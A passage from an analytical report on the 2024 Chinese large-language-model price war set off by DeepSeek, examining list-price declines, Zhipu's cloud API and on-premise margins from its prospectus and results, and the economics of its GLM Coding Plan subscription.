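| The same 17 and seven models from Moonshot, Baichuan and 01.AI | 41% |

Light models can easily produce an average price cut of 92%. Replacing Qwen-Turbo with Qwen-Long in the first row raises the average from 90% to 95%. Flagships can't produce an average anywhere near 92%, at least in May. (iFlytek's flagship price counts as unchanged here, as in the brokerage's data, though *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) described it as a cut.) Flagship prices fell later, so the average cut through January 2025 would be higher than 25%, but China Innovation Watch doesn't give the prices needed to calculate how much higher.

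There seem to be no published data on the average price customers paid. It could have fallen by less than list prices if customers had already negotiated discounts or mostly used flagships, or by more if they switched to cheaper models. If the insurer moved from ERNIE 4.0 to Qwen-Long, its monthly bill would fall from RMB12,000 to RMB65, a saving of 99.5%, even though Baidu hadn't changed ERNIE 4.0's price. Baidu would lose the whole RMB12,000. An independent developer may be hurt more by losing customers than by cutting its own prices, and list prices don't show those lost customers.

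### How much prices would have fallen without DeepSeek

Prices were also falling outside China. OpenAI cut its price per token by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At a steady rate, that is a fall of about 60% every eight months, the length of the period the 92% figure covers. OpenAI's prices had started falling long before DeepSeek-V2 launched, and it released GPT-4o at half the price of its predecessor a week after that launch, too soon for the lower price to have been a response.

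OpenAI's figure tracks one company's best models, which also improved over the period. The research group Epoch AI instead fixed a level of performance and looked for the cheapest model that reached it. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, which is equivalent to 91% over eight months. Across the benchmarks and performance levels that Epoch AI examined, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, or 77% to 99% over eight months.

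So a customer who only wanted the same quality for less money could have expected prices to fall by about 92% anyway. Very little of that decline depended on DeepSeek. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, in Epoch AI's blend of input and output prices. By March 2024, two months before DeepSeek-V2 was released, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku matched GPT-4's science score for $0.50, or 99% less. DeepSeek's models set a new low price in only three of Epoch AI's 21 series.

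Epoch AI's data probably put some price cuts too early. They list Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13 in May 2024, when Google was charging $0.35 for input alone. The $0.13 fits prices Google introduced later. The data show prices falling before May 2024 even without this model, but including it changes the exact rate of decline.

A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported Stanford's AI Index finding that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens. Claude 3 Haiku already outperformed GPT-3.5 at $0.50 before DeepSeek-V2 was released, so the price had fallen about 40-fold by then and fell about sevenfold afterward.

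These comparisons apply less well to China, because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT there and Epoch AI's data contain few Chinese models. A Chinese bank could not simply switch to Claude 3 Haiku, and Baidu could keep charging RMB120 (about $16.50) for ERNIE 4.0 even though GPT-4 Turbo cost $15 in Epoch AI's blend and scored higher on Chinese-language tests. Chinese customers didn't benefit much until a company in China cut its prices.

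There were signs that another company would have cut prices if DeepSeek had not. Baidu said it had reduced the cost of running its models to 1% of the original level, but it had passed on little of the saving. The only 2023 price cut that KrASIA mentions was 20%. Lim noted that Alibaba, Tencent and the retailer JD were already in a price war over cloud computing. ByteDance was new to selling models, which gave it a strong reason to start with low prices. It announced them only nine days after DeepSeek announced its own, so it may well have planned them before then.

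But a gradual trend doesn't easily explain why six companies announced low prices within 16 days of DeepSeek's launch. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social network Weibo, told Zheng's newspaper that once one internet company cuts its prices, the others must follow or fall behind, because their models are too similar to keep customers. DeepSeek probably brought the cuts forward by some months and made them steeper. This may have mattered a good deal to Zhipu and MiniMax, since they had less time to reduce their costs or find other revenue. Even without DeepSeek, API prices would probably have fallen before their listings.

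### Chinese prices in late 2026

By late 2026 the flagships had caught up with the light models on price. The table below compares what the insurer would pay each month for its 100 million tokens. Where DeepSeek has two figures, the lower is the off-peak price. Alibaba's prices, converted at about 7 yuan to the dollar, come from an undated Alibaba Cloud list that includes Qwen3-Max, a flagship from September 2025. They apply to requests of up to 32,000 tokens, and longer requests cost up to two and a half times as much.

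| Model | Input | Output | Insurer's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.0 or Qwen-Max, early May 2024 | 120 | 120 | RMB12,000 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6 | 24 | RMB780 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4.5 / 9 | 13.5 / 27 | RMB540 / 1,080 |
| GLM-3-Turbo, after the May 2024 cut | 1 | 1 | RMB100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 / 2 | 4 / 8 | RMB130 / 260 |

The insurer would pay 91% to 96% less for one of these newer flagships than for a flagship in early May 2024, and would get a far better model. Flagship prices therefore also fell by about 92%, but over more than eight months. The list price of cheap models has risen slightly since Zhipu's cut, even at night.

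Chinese companies still watch DeepSeek's prices. In 2026 the phone maker Xiaomi cut the price of using its models by up to 99% to bring its MiMo-V2.5 Pro into line with DeepSeek, according to SuanNi's *Xiaomi Slashes Token Prices by Up to 99%*. DeepSeek raised its own prices later, in August.

By then American companies were also responding to Chinese prices. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% last summer as customers in the United States and Europe tried Chinese alternatives, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) put V4 Flash's output price at 28 cents per million tokens, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which performed only slightly better on coding tests. DeepSeek now charges about $0.60 to $1.20 for V4.1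 Flash's output, still at least 95% less than the $25 for Opus 4.8.

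## What the price war did to Zhipu's cloud API

On 5 June 2024, less than four weeks after cutting the price of GLM-3-Turbo, Zhipu announced a second round of price cuts. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said this was not "a simple price war". *Disruptive Pricing*, an article on a small AI news site, quotes him as saying that Zhipu had lowered its costs through technical innovation. Dong, a reporter for TechNode, cites an interview from the same day in which Zhang went further, saying that Zhipu could join the price war and "do it without losing money".

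Figures in Zhipu's prospectus show that its cloud segment cost more to run than it earned in the second half of 2024, the first full half-year after the cuts. But most of the fall in the segment's margin since 2022 had come before DeepSeek-V2 was released.

### Which models became cheaper

Zhipu doesn't seem to have cut its flagship's list price in May or June. Dong reported that it had cut the price of GLM-4 by more than half, to RMB0.10 per 1,000 tokens, but that is RMB100 per million, the same price as in May. China Money Network also lists GLM-4 at about RMB100 in June. A cut of more than half would mean that GLM-4 had previously cost over RMB200 per million, far more than the RMB120 that Baidu and Alibaba charged for their flagships. Dong also wrote that Zhipu cut the price of the newest version, GLM-4-0520, in May, but that version cost RMB100 too.

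In June, Zhipu added cheaper models alongside its flagship. The table shows the new prices and what the insurer from the earlier examples would pay for its 100 million tokens a month.

| Model, June 2024 | Price per million tokens | Insurer's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | RMB100 | RMB10,000 |
| GLM-4-Air Extreme | RMB10 | RMB1,000 |
| GLM-4-Air | RMB1 | RMB100 |
| GLM-4-Flash | RMB0.1 | RMB10 |

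The reports may disagree because of the units. GLM-4 cost RMB0.1 per thousand tokens and GLM-4-Flash cost RMB0.1 per million, so the two prices are easy to confuse.

GLM-4's price hadn't changed, but a customer who found GLM-4-Air good enough could now save 99% by switching to it. Zhipu was in effect offering its flagship customers the same saving they could get from a rival, and keeping 1% of the revenue from those who switched.

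Zhipu gave up very little revenue when it made GLM-4-Flash free in August 2024. Its models were processing more than 40 billion tokens a day in June, according to Dong, and that many tokens would have brought in only about RMB4,000 a day at GLM-4-Flash's earlier price. Zhipu probably spent more than that on computing for users who paid nothing, and probably lost more than that from any paying customers who switched to the free model.

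Zhipu matched DeepSeek's input price in May 2024, then undercut DeepSeek the following year. In April 2025 it priced GLM-Z1-Air, a model for step-by-step reasoning, at one-thirtieth of the price of DeepSeek's R1, according to datayuan's *Zhipu AI released a new generation of open source model*. That works out at about RMB0.5 per million output tokens.

### From a 76% margin to a loss

Zhipu doesn't report API revenue separately from the rest of its cloud segment, which also includes subscriptions and paid features in its chatbot and other apps. The figures below come from Zhipu's draft prospectus, except those for the second half of 2024, which are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

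| Cloud segment | Revenue (RMB million) | Direct cost (RMB million) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76.1% |
| 2023 | 11.9 | 8.2 | 31.0% |
| 2024 | 48.5 | 46.9 | 3.4% |
| First half of 2024 | 18.1 | 12.9 | 28.6% |
| Second half of 2024 | 30.4 | 33.9 | −11.7% |
| First half of 2025 | 29.1 | 29.2 | −0.4% |

The cloud API's margin was 3.4% for 2024 as a whole, but almost all of the decline from 2023 came in the second half. The first-half margin was only slightly lower than in 2023, even though seven weeks of that half came after the GLM-3-Turbo price cut. In the second half, the margin fell by 40 percentage points. Revenue grew by 68% from the first half to the second, but costs grew by 163%, and the segment made a second-half gross loss of RMB3.55 million ($0.5 million).

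The figures for the first half of 2024 are unaudited, so the figures derived from them are somewhat less certain than the annual ones. If Zhipu recorded some costs late, such as year-end staff bonuses, the first half would look better than it really was and the second half worse. But it would take a large error to make the two margins equal. About RMB4.6 million of costs would have to move from the second half to the first, which would raise the first half's costs by about 35%.

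By the usual measure, Zhang was wrong about not losing money, but he may have been thinking only of computing costs. Zhipu spent RMB21.7 million on computing fees within its direct costs across the whole company in the second half of 2024, and some of that was for preparing models for on-premise customers. Cloud revenue of RMB30.4 million covered the full amount. Because computing fees were no higher than that, at least RMB12.2 million of the cloud segment's costs must have been for something other than rented computing, such as wages or depreciation of Zhipu's own servers.

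### How much of the fall came from price cuts

The margin had already dropped by 45 points between 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek-V2 went on sale. In the Financial Information section of its final prospectus, Zhipu attributes that drop to intense competition, which had lowered API prices, and to its own price cuts. By this account, Zhipu was cutting prices to win customers a year before DeepSeek did. It gives much the same explanation for 2024 and the first half of 2025, when it says its cloud prices fell "in line with the market trend".

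That explanation is probably incomplete for 2023. The 2022 margin came from revenue of only RMB2.6 million, which a handful of customers could have supplied, and Zhipu recorded no computing fees among its direct costs that year. In 2023 it recorded RMB12.0 million in computing fees, which it attributes to processing more requests for more customers. When a company starts paying for computing, its margin falls even if its prices stay the same. The 2023 margin of 31% is therefore a better starting point for measuring the effect of competition than the 2022 margin of 76%.

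The drop in margin in the second half of 2024 is much easier to connect with the price war, because it came straight after the cuts and revenue was large enough for the margin to be meaningful. But the accounts don't show how far the average price fell. Zhipu spent RMB0.71 on direct costs for every yuan of cloud revenue in the first half of 2024 and RMB1.12 in the second. If the cost of serving a given amount of use had stayed the same, the average price would have fallen by 36%. If that cost had halved, which is plausible given the new, smaller models, the price would have fallen by 68%. For the price to have fallen by 92%, the cost would have had to drop by 87% within half a year.

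Free use also affects the margin, but some of its cost may not appear in the cloud segment. Zhipu records the cost of computing used for sales and promotion under marketing expenses, which gross margin excludes. The prospectus doesn't specify what this computing was for, but it could well include free tokens for new customers and free models. The table shows what the cloud margin would have been if all of this computing had been for free use of cloud services and Zhipu had counted it as a direct cost.

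| Period | Computing for sales and promotion (RMB million) | Reported cloud margin | Margin with this computing included |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 2.3 | 28.6% | 16.0% |
| Second half of 2024 | 10.6 | −11.7% | −46.4% |
| First half of 2025 | 20.6 | −0.4% | −71.1% |

These adjusted margins are the worst case, because Zhipu may have used some of this computing to demonstrate models to on-premise customers. Still, they cast doubt on the apparent recovery in early 2025. The reported margin improved by 11 percentage points because direct costs fell by RMB4.7 million while revenue fell slightly, but the cost of promotional computing rose by RMB10.0 million over the same period. Zhipu may have been giving away more of its service and recording the cost as marketing.

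The price war did little financial damage to Zhipu's cloud API. If the cloud segment had kept its 28.6% margin on the same revenue in the second half of 2024, Zhipu would have earned about RMB12 million more. It spent RMB1,336 million on research in those six months. *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (Cheng, 2024) reports that start-up executives at a Beijing conference in June 2024 expected the price war to speed up the launch of more advanced models. If they were right, the price war may have cost Zhipu far more in research spending than in lost API profit.

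### Why more use did not make up for lower prices

After an 80% price cut, a company needs to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Zhipu's cloud revenue grew in the second half of 2024 but fell by 4%, to RMB29.1 million, in the first half of 2025. The prospectus reports 60.7% growth for the first half of 2025 because it compares it with the first half of 2024, and all of that growth came in the second half of 2024. Comparing consecutive halves is fair because cloud revenue is spread more evenly over time than on-premise revenue.

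Business customers can't always use more of a model just because it is cheaper. The insurer has 20,000 claims to summarise each month whatever the price of a token. To use five times as many tokens, it would have to find new work for the model, such as answering customers' letters, and build and test the software for it. Fang and colleagues expected little short-term effect on Chinese businesses for similar reasons.

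Much of Zhipu's usage also brought in very little money. In June 2024 it told reporters that it had 300,000 enterprise-level customers. If all of them had bought cloud services, they would have paid an average of RMB60 each in the first half of that year. At GLM-4's list price, the 40 billion tokens a day would have brought in RMB4 million. Cloud revenue, including subscriptions, averaged RMB165,000 a day in the second half of 2024. Even if usage hadn't grown after June, Zhipu could have sold at most about 4% of those tokens at that price. The token count probably includes Zhipu's chatbot, which most people used for free.

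Zhipu reported average use of 4.2 trillion tokens a day in November 2025, more than 100 times the June 2024 figure. But it released two much stronger models in July and September 2025, so we can't infer from this growth how customers responded to the earlier price cuts. CGTN reported that Zhipu's platform had 2.9 million users in January 2026, when the company listed, and that 15% of them paid.

Customers who did want more tokens could buy them from many other sellers. Zhipu's rivals cut their prices within days, and several gave their light models away, so Zhipu missed the chance to gain a lot of business as the only cheap seller. 王 and 王 named winning users as one of the main motives for the cuts across the industry, along with lower costs and access to data. When every seller cuts prices to win the same users, those users get most of the benefit. DeepSeek then released R1 in January 2025,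 which gave Chinese customers a strong and cheap alternative just as Zhipu's cloud revenue stopped growing. The timing suggests that R1 took some of Zhipu's customers, although the segment figures don't show how many left.

In its draft prospectus, Zhipu describes directing its sales and marketing resources toward cloud-based deployment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low API prices had driven it back to on-premise work. It was spending money to build up the cloud business even though the on-premise business had much better margins.

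At a conference in July 2024, Zhang said that the commercial logic of the price war was not normal and would not last long, as Wallstreetcn's *Zhang Peng, CEO of Zhipu AI* (2024) reported. The price war lasted at least another year, and when Zhipu listed in January 2026, its chairman, Liu Debing, still said that "hyper-competition" had pushed prices down in China. He presented Zhipu's price, one-seventh of its rivals', as an advantage abroad. By then the cloud segment was making a gross profit again. Caixin Global's *Zhipu revenue rises nearly 400% as cloud business gains ground* (2026) credits a sharp shift toward cloud services for the jump in Zhipu's total revenue to RMB954 million in the first half of 2026.

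## Zhipu's on-premise contracts

Zhipu's on-premise revenue grew quickly after May 2024, but it had also roughly doubled the year before, when it made up a larger share of the total. This casts doubt on the common account that Zhipu moved into on-premise work because the price war had ruined its API business. In the second half of 2024, on-premise contracts earned a gross profit of RMB157 million ($22 million), while the cloud segment made a small gross loss. From 2025, Zhipu kept less of each on-premise contract as profit.

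### How a contract works

Zhipu sells each on-premise deployment as a package. The price depends on the models the customer wants, the computing power included and the work needed to install it. The customer pays either once or every year.

Zhipu's staff find out what data the customer has, what rules apply to it and what jobs the model will do. They then adapt the model by training it further on the customer's data or writing detailed instructions for it. They install it with software for running it, and the customer checks the installation and formally accepts it. Zhipu still has to fix faults under warranty, for which it set aside RMB12.2 million in 2024.

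If the customer has no suitable servers, Zhipu's hardware partners can supply them, and the package price can include them. Heavy use of the installed model costs Zhipu nothing, which helps explain why on-premise work had a much higher margin.

Zhipu records revenue from an on-premise contract only when the customer accepts the work, so if a customer signs in March and accepts in December, all the revenue counts toward the second half of the year. But Zhipu generally bills these customers in stages as the work progresses.

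Banks, state companies and government agencies choose on-premise deployment mainly to keep control of their data. Public-sector clients prefer it for privacy reasons, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Customers can also train the model on confidential documents without sending them to anyone else. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside server gains very little from a 90% cut in API prices. Zhipu also argues that some companies don't want to buy AI from an internet group that competes with them, which gives an independent developer an advantage over Alibaba or Tencent.

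Zhipu names Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment site, as one of its customers in its prospectus. Zhipu helped it build a chatbot for jobseekers and recruiters. A site like this can keep candidates' CVs on its own servers by running the model there, whereas using an API would send Zhipu each CV that the chatbot reads.

### Who bought the contracts

Telecom companies, which are mostly state-owned in China, accounted for 13.6% of Zhipu's on-premise revenue in the first half of 2025, and other public-sector clients accounted for 29.4%. Together they made up 43%, or about RMB70 million ($10 million). ChinaTalk reports these shares for the first nine months of the year, but the figures in Zhipu's prospectus stop at the end of June.

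State customers were not new. Zhipu's five largest customers in 2022 included a Beijing government agency responsible for technology policy, which paid RMB6.5 million.

Southeast Asia supplied 11.1% of Zhipu's on-premise revenue in the first half of 2025, up from 0.4% in 2024. One contract can explain the whole increase, because the region's revenue for the half-year was RMB17.927 million, exactly the amount that a single Malaysian telecom company paid. CGTN connects these sales with Zhipu's "sovereign AI" push, in which the company works with ten Southeast Asian countries and ten others in China's Belt and Road programme to build AI systems under national control.

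Zhipu lists its five largest customers for 2022, 2023, 2024 and the first half of 2025, and no customer appears twice. A public university in Shenzhen, for example, paid RMB0.4 million in 2023, RMB31 million in 2024 and nothing in the first half of 2025. Zhipu had to keep finding large new projects to maintain its revenue, while a satisfied API customer continues to pay every month.

### Whether the price war pushed Zhipu into this business

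The 2025 figures in the table below come from the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which Zhipu published under its legal name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The 2026 figures come from the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, which Zhipu published after changing its legal name to Z.AI. Second-half figures are the full-year figures minus the first-half figures.

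| Period | On-premise revenue (RMB million) | Share of total revenue | Gross margin | Share of total gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 54.8 | 95.5% | 53.6% | 93.7% |
| 2023 | 112.6 | 90.4% | 68.2% | 95.4% |
| 2024 | 263.9 | 84.5% | 66.0% | 99.1% |
| 2025 | 534.0 | 73.7% | 48.8% | 87.9% |
| First half of 2024 | 26.8 | 59.7% | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Second half of 2024 | 237.1 | 88.6% | 66.4% | 102.3% |
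| First half of 2025 | 161.8 | 84.8% | 59.1% | 100.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 372.2 | 69.8% | 44.4% | 82.1% |
| First half of 2026 | 128.7 | 13.5% | 37.9% | 19.4% |

On-premise work made up a smaller share of Zhipu's revenue each year, including the two years after DeepSeek's price cut. On-premise revenue still grew by 105% in 2023, 134% in 2024 and 102% in 2025. Growth was somewhat faster in 2024, the year of the price war, but this revenue had already more than doubled in 2023.

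The on-premise share of Zhipu's revenue rose from 59.7% in the first half of 2024 to 84.8% in the first half of 2025, but this reflects the timing of installations more than a pivot after the price war. Customers accepted very few installations in early 2024, and 90% of that year's on-premise revenue came in the second half. State bodies in China budget by calendar year, so they probably push to finish projects by December. From July 2024 to June 2025, a period that includes one first half and one second half, the share was 87%, slightly higher than in calendar 2024 but lower than in 2023.

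Zhipu says in its *Interim Results Announcement* that its early models couldn't complete a whole task independently, so customers bought them as tools to adapt and connect to their own systems. It says on-premise installation was the natural choice because of requirements for data security and control. Companies tend to make their own histories sound orderly, but this explanation, unlike the common account, fits the 95.5% share in 2022.

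A better argument for the common account is that the cloud business would have grown much larger if API prices had not fallen. Cloud revenue in the second half of 2024 was RMB30.4 million. If the average price had fallen by 68%, the higher of the two earlier estimates, the same use at the old price would have brought in RMB95 million. On-premise work would then have supplied 71% of revenue for that half-year instead of 89%. This overstates the effect, because customers would have used less at the higher price. So the price war may well have kept Zhipu dependent on on-premise contracts for longer, but they would have been its main business even without it.

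The price war had a clearer effect on where Zhipu's profit came from. On-premise contracts supplied 95.4% of gross profit in 2023 and 99.1% in 2024. In the first half of 2025 they supplied slightly more than all of it, because the cloud segment made a small gross loss. Zhipu came to depend on these contracts for profit, though it did not shift its sales toward them. Even so, their gross profit in 2024 was RMB174 million, only about 8% of the RMB2,195 million that Zhipu spent on research and development.

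### Why the contracts became less profitable

Zhipu's on-premise margin fell from 68.2% in 2023 to 59.1% in the first half of 2025 and 44.4% in the second. The company attributes the full-year decline in 2025 to putting more delivery resources into meeting customers' needs. Direct costs tripled that year while revenue doubled, so direct costs per yuan of on-premise revenue rose from RMB0.34 in 2024 to RMB0.51 in 2025.

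The accounts don't show whether customers got more work for the same money or paid less for the same work. If a typical project had still cost Zhipu the same amount to deliver, prices would have had to fall by about a third to produce these figures.

TechNode reported a far larger drop, with prices for custom projects falling from over RMB10 million to as little as RMB200,000. The projects probably differed in scope, so this isn't a like-for-like cut of 98%. Zhipu's five largest customers in the first half of 2025 each paid between RMB9 million and RMB21 million, so large contracts still existed. A RMB200,000 project is more likely to be a basic installation with little custom work. Still, customers who find a basic installation good enough no longer need the expensive one.

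In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 under a licence that allows free commercial use. This made basic installations much more attractive, because integrators, the IT companies that assemble and install systems for other organisations, could now install a strong reasoning model without paying its developer. Three of Zhipu's five largest customers in that half-year were IT service companies, which together paid Zhipu about RMB40 million. Companies like these could install R1 instead of paying Zhipu for a licence.

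In the earlier example, the insurer's RMB2 million contract costs Zhipu RMB700,000 to carry out. If an integrator offers to install R1 for RMB1 million and Zhipu matches that price, Zhipu's margin falls from 65% to 30%, even though token prices have not changed.

R1 was free to license but expensive to run. At one byte each, its 671 billion parameters fill about nine 80-gigabyte chips. Zhipu could offer a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, small enough for one such chip. Frost & Sullivan, the consultancy Zhipu hired for its prospectus, found that this model performed about as well as a rival's model of R1's size, at a twentieth of the computing cost. A customer that had to buy its own servers might therefore have spent less with Zhipu, even after paying for a licence.

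Zhipu also gave its own models away, publishing the weights of its flagship, GLM-4.5, when it released the model in July 2025. Customers could download it and hire someone else to install it, so Zhipu had to earn its fee mainly from adaptation, support and the software around the model. This work takes more staff time than selling a licence.

The 2025 margins by product fit this explanation. Most of Zhipu's on-premise revenue comes from general-purpose models and agents, which are programs that use a model and the customer's own software to carry out business tasks. The margin on general-purpose models fell from 69.6% in 2024 to 47.0% in 2025, while the margin on agents rose from 49.3% to 52.3%. Free weights can replace the model more easily than they can replace the agent software, so competition from them should hurt general-purpose models more. Zhipu's own explanation is that customers'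 needs became more varied, which raised delivery costs.

Zhipu's on-premise revenue doubled in 2025, so there is little sign that DeepSeek's free weights reduced its sales. R1's fame may even have helped by persuading more organisations that they wanted their own model. Judging by Zhipu's margins, DeepSeek seems to have hurt the profit on each contract more than the number of contracts, but the accounts don't identify customers who chose DeepSeek over Zhipu.

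### Late payment and staff

On-premise customers could also take a long time to pay. Customers owed Zhipu RMB339 million ($48 million) at the end of 2025, up from RMB100 million a year earlier. Some of that increase was normal, because Zhipu sends many of its invoices late in the year. But unpaid bills were 3.4 times as high as a year earlier, while second-half revenue doubled.

Some customers paid slowly. At the end of 2025, Zhipu was owed RMB263 million, net of an allowance for bad debts, on invoices issued since July. Six months later, RMB109 million of that, or 42%, was still unpaid. Most of this debt was probably for on-premise work, since cloud customers must pay either in advance or within 60 days of the invoice. Zhipu's total allowance for bad debts rose from RMB9 million at the end of 2024 to RMB36 million a year later and RMB62 million in June 2026.

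Zhipu has to pay engineers and suppliers while it waits. Its inventories and the costs of unfinished contracts rose from RMB32 million to RMB126 million during 2025. In Beijing Business Today's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), Li Di, founder of the AI company Nextie, described custom enterprise delivery as expensive and slow to turn over. He thought selling API use solved this problem, but called it a return to the familiar cloud computing business rather than a new business model.

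Zhipu's total workforce grew from 883 employees in June 2025 to 1,094 in December, even though fewer custom projects should require fewer people to install them. If Zhipu cut jobs in its delivery teams during those months, it hired more people elsewhere. The total then fell to 981 in June 2026, when on-premise revenue was also falling.

### The decline in 2026

Zhipu's on-premise revenue fell by a fifth between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to RMB128.7 million ($19 million). Its share of total revenue fell from 84.8% to 13.5%, mostly because cloud revenue grew to RMB825 million. If on-premise revenue had not fallen, its share would still have dropped to 16.4%.

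Zhipu also reports a 54.6% fall in revenue from "enterprise-level general-purpose large models". That revenue is only part of the on-premise segment, as the figures in RMB million show.

| On-premise revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 147.6 | 67.0 | −54.6% |
| Agents | 13.7 | 55.6 | +304.4% |
| Technical services and others | 0.5 | 6.1 | about 13 times as much |
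| Whole segment | 161.8 | 128.7 | −20% |

Zhipu's sales of general-purpose models fell by RMB80.5 million, while revenue rose by RMB41.8 million from agents and RMB5.6 million from technical services. The older business of installing a model therefore shrank much faster than the segment as a whole.

In the *Interim Results Announcement*, Zhipu presents the decline as its own decision, saying it "proactively scaled back" licensing on-premise models and became more selective about projects and industries. It also says some customers moved to its API. This does not necessarily hurt Zhipu, because regular smaller payments can replace a single large one.

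The margins make the first part of this explanation less convincing. A company that turns down its worst projects should have a higher margin on those it keeps, at least once it has cut staff and other costs to match, but Zhipu's on-premise margin fell from 59.1% to 37.9%. Zhipu partly blames the growing share of agents, but agents had the higher margin in early 2025. If each product line had kept its 2025 margin, the change in what Zhipu sold would have raised the segment's margin to 61.5%. The whole decline came from lower margins within the lines, from 58.5% to 42.3% on general-purpose models and from 64.6% to 35.6% on agents. Zhipu also says, more plausibly, that some delivery and maintenance costs stayed the same as model sales fell, and that new agent projects needed a lot of development work.

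In April 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected on-premise revenue to more than double to 1.2 billion that year, even as the cloud business overtook it. S&P Global labels the amounts as Hong Kong dollars, but its 2025 figure matches Zhipu's accounts in yuan. To reach RMB1.2 billion, Zhipu would need about RMB1.07 billion of on-premise revenue in the second half. If sales rise between the two halves as they did in 2025, it will get about RMB296 million.

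## Zhipu's $3 coding subscription and the growth of its cloud revenue

Zhipu's cloud revenue rose from RMB29 million in the first half of 2025 to RMB825 million ($123 million) in the first half of 2026. Between those periods, Zhipu began selling the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription that lets programmers use its GLM models for a flat monthly fee, advertised at $3. Zhipu launched the plan about 16 months after the first price cuts and raised its price about five months after launch. This timing is evidence against the common account that the subscription was another product of the price war.

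### What subscribers got for $3

Baumann (2025) reported in *zAI and Cline deliver frontier-level AI coding for just $3* on 18 September 2025 that the cheapest version of Zhipu's coding subscription, Lite, cost $3 for the first month and $6 a month after that. Pro cost $15 for the first month and then $30 a month. Lite subscribers could send 120 prompts every five hours, and Pro subscribers could send 600. A third version, Max, offered four times as much use as Pro for twice the price.

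A prompt is one request from the programmer, such as an instruction to fix a bug. A coding agent works in many steps, so one prompt leads to 15–20 calls to the model, by Zhipu's later estimate.

Zhipu didn't need its own programming tool to sell the plan. Subscribers copy an API key, a code that identifies them, from Zhipu's website into a tool such as Cline, which Baumann's employer makes. Zhipu's *Overview* of the plan also lists Claude Code, which the American company Anthropic makes for its own Claude models. A programmer can keep using Claude Code and pay Zhipu for the model.

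GLM-4.5, which Zhipu released on 28 July 2025, made this possible. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Made-in-Beijing' Large-Scale Model GLM-4.5 Released, Drawing Global Media Attention* (2025) describes it as a foundation for agents. Baumann reported that GLM-4.5 called tools successfully 90.6% of the time, against 89.5% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. But Cline had an interest in promoting the plan, and much of the early evidence came from Zhipu. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the model had placed third in Zhipu's own tests, behind OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. He had not yet seen any independent tests.

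Zhipu released GLM-4.6 in September and GLM-4.7 in December. In its sustainability report, Zhipu claims that GLM-4.6 matched Claude Sonnet 4 at coding and that GLM-4.7 was the best coding model in China. Programmers seem to have found the models good enough for the price. Zhipu's coding subscription had more than 242,000 paying developers by the time the company published its 2025 results.

### How light users pay for heavy ones

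Suppose two of the insurer's programmers subscribe to Lite. One sends 100 prompts a month, and the other sends 100 every working day, or 2,500 a month. Each prompt takes 15 calls of 20,000 tokens, or 300,000 tokens in total. Of every 1,000 tokens, 945 are cached input, 50 are new input and 5 are output, which is roughly the mix assumed in Zhipu's estimates of how much a subscriber can use.

The table shows what these tokens would cost through the API. Zhipu's *Pricing* page lists GLM-4.5 at $0.11 per million tokens for cached input, $0.60 for new input and $2.20 for output.

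| One month | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30 million | 750 million |
| Cached input | $3.12 | $77.96 |
| New input | $0.90 | $22.50 |
| Output | $0.33 | $8.25 |
| Total at API prices | $4.35 | $108.71 |
| Lite subscription, first month | $3 | $3 |
| Lite subscription, later months | $6 | $6 |

After the first month, the light user pays more for the subscription than for the same tokens through the API. The heavy user gets $109 worth of tokens for $6.

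Zhipu's loss on the heavy user depends on its cost per token, which it doesn't publish. If that cost is half the list price, Zhipu earns $3.83 a month from the light user and loses $48.36 on the heavy one. It then needs 13 light users to cover each heavy user, or more than 60 if everyone pays the $3 introductory price.

Caching makes the plan much less risky because Zhipu doesn't have to process the same code again. If Zhipu charged the full input price for repeated text, the heavy user's tokens would be worth $456 instead of $109.

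The original limits did little to protect against heavy use. A program running day and night on a $6 subscription could send 17,280 prompts in 30 days, worth about $750 at API prices. Anthropic had already run into this problem. When it announced weekly limits in July 2025, it said that one customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models on a $200 plan (quoted in Willison, 2025).

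Zhipu also introduced weekly limits. On 30 April 2026 it stopped renewing older subscriptions that lacked them and offered those customers two free months and a temporary 50% discount on a new plan. On 30 July it replaced the prompt limits for new subscribers with credits, which take account of how many tokens each prompt uses. Lite includes 10,000 credits a week. With Zhipu's latest flagship, GLM-5.3, 10,000 tokens use 1.7 credits if they are cached input, 6.9 if new input and 24 if output. Outside busy hours, they use half as many credits.

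The credits limit Zhipu's losses much more tightly than the original limits did. A Lite subscriber can use 48–97 million tokens a week. The cloud company Cloudflare sells GLM-5.3 for $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output, the same prices Zhipu charged for GLM-5.1. At those prices, a month's full allowance is worth $70 to $140, or four to eight times the current $18 fee. Under the original limits, a subscriber could use tokens worth up to about 125 times the regular fee.

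### Cheap Chinese APIs or expensive American agents

The price war gave Zhipu some reason to try subscriptions. Its cloud segment had stopped growing and made no gross profit in the first half of 2025. A subscription brings in money every month, and a customer who has already paid has less reason to compare the price of each call.

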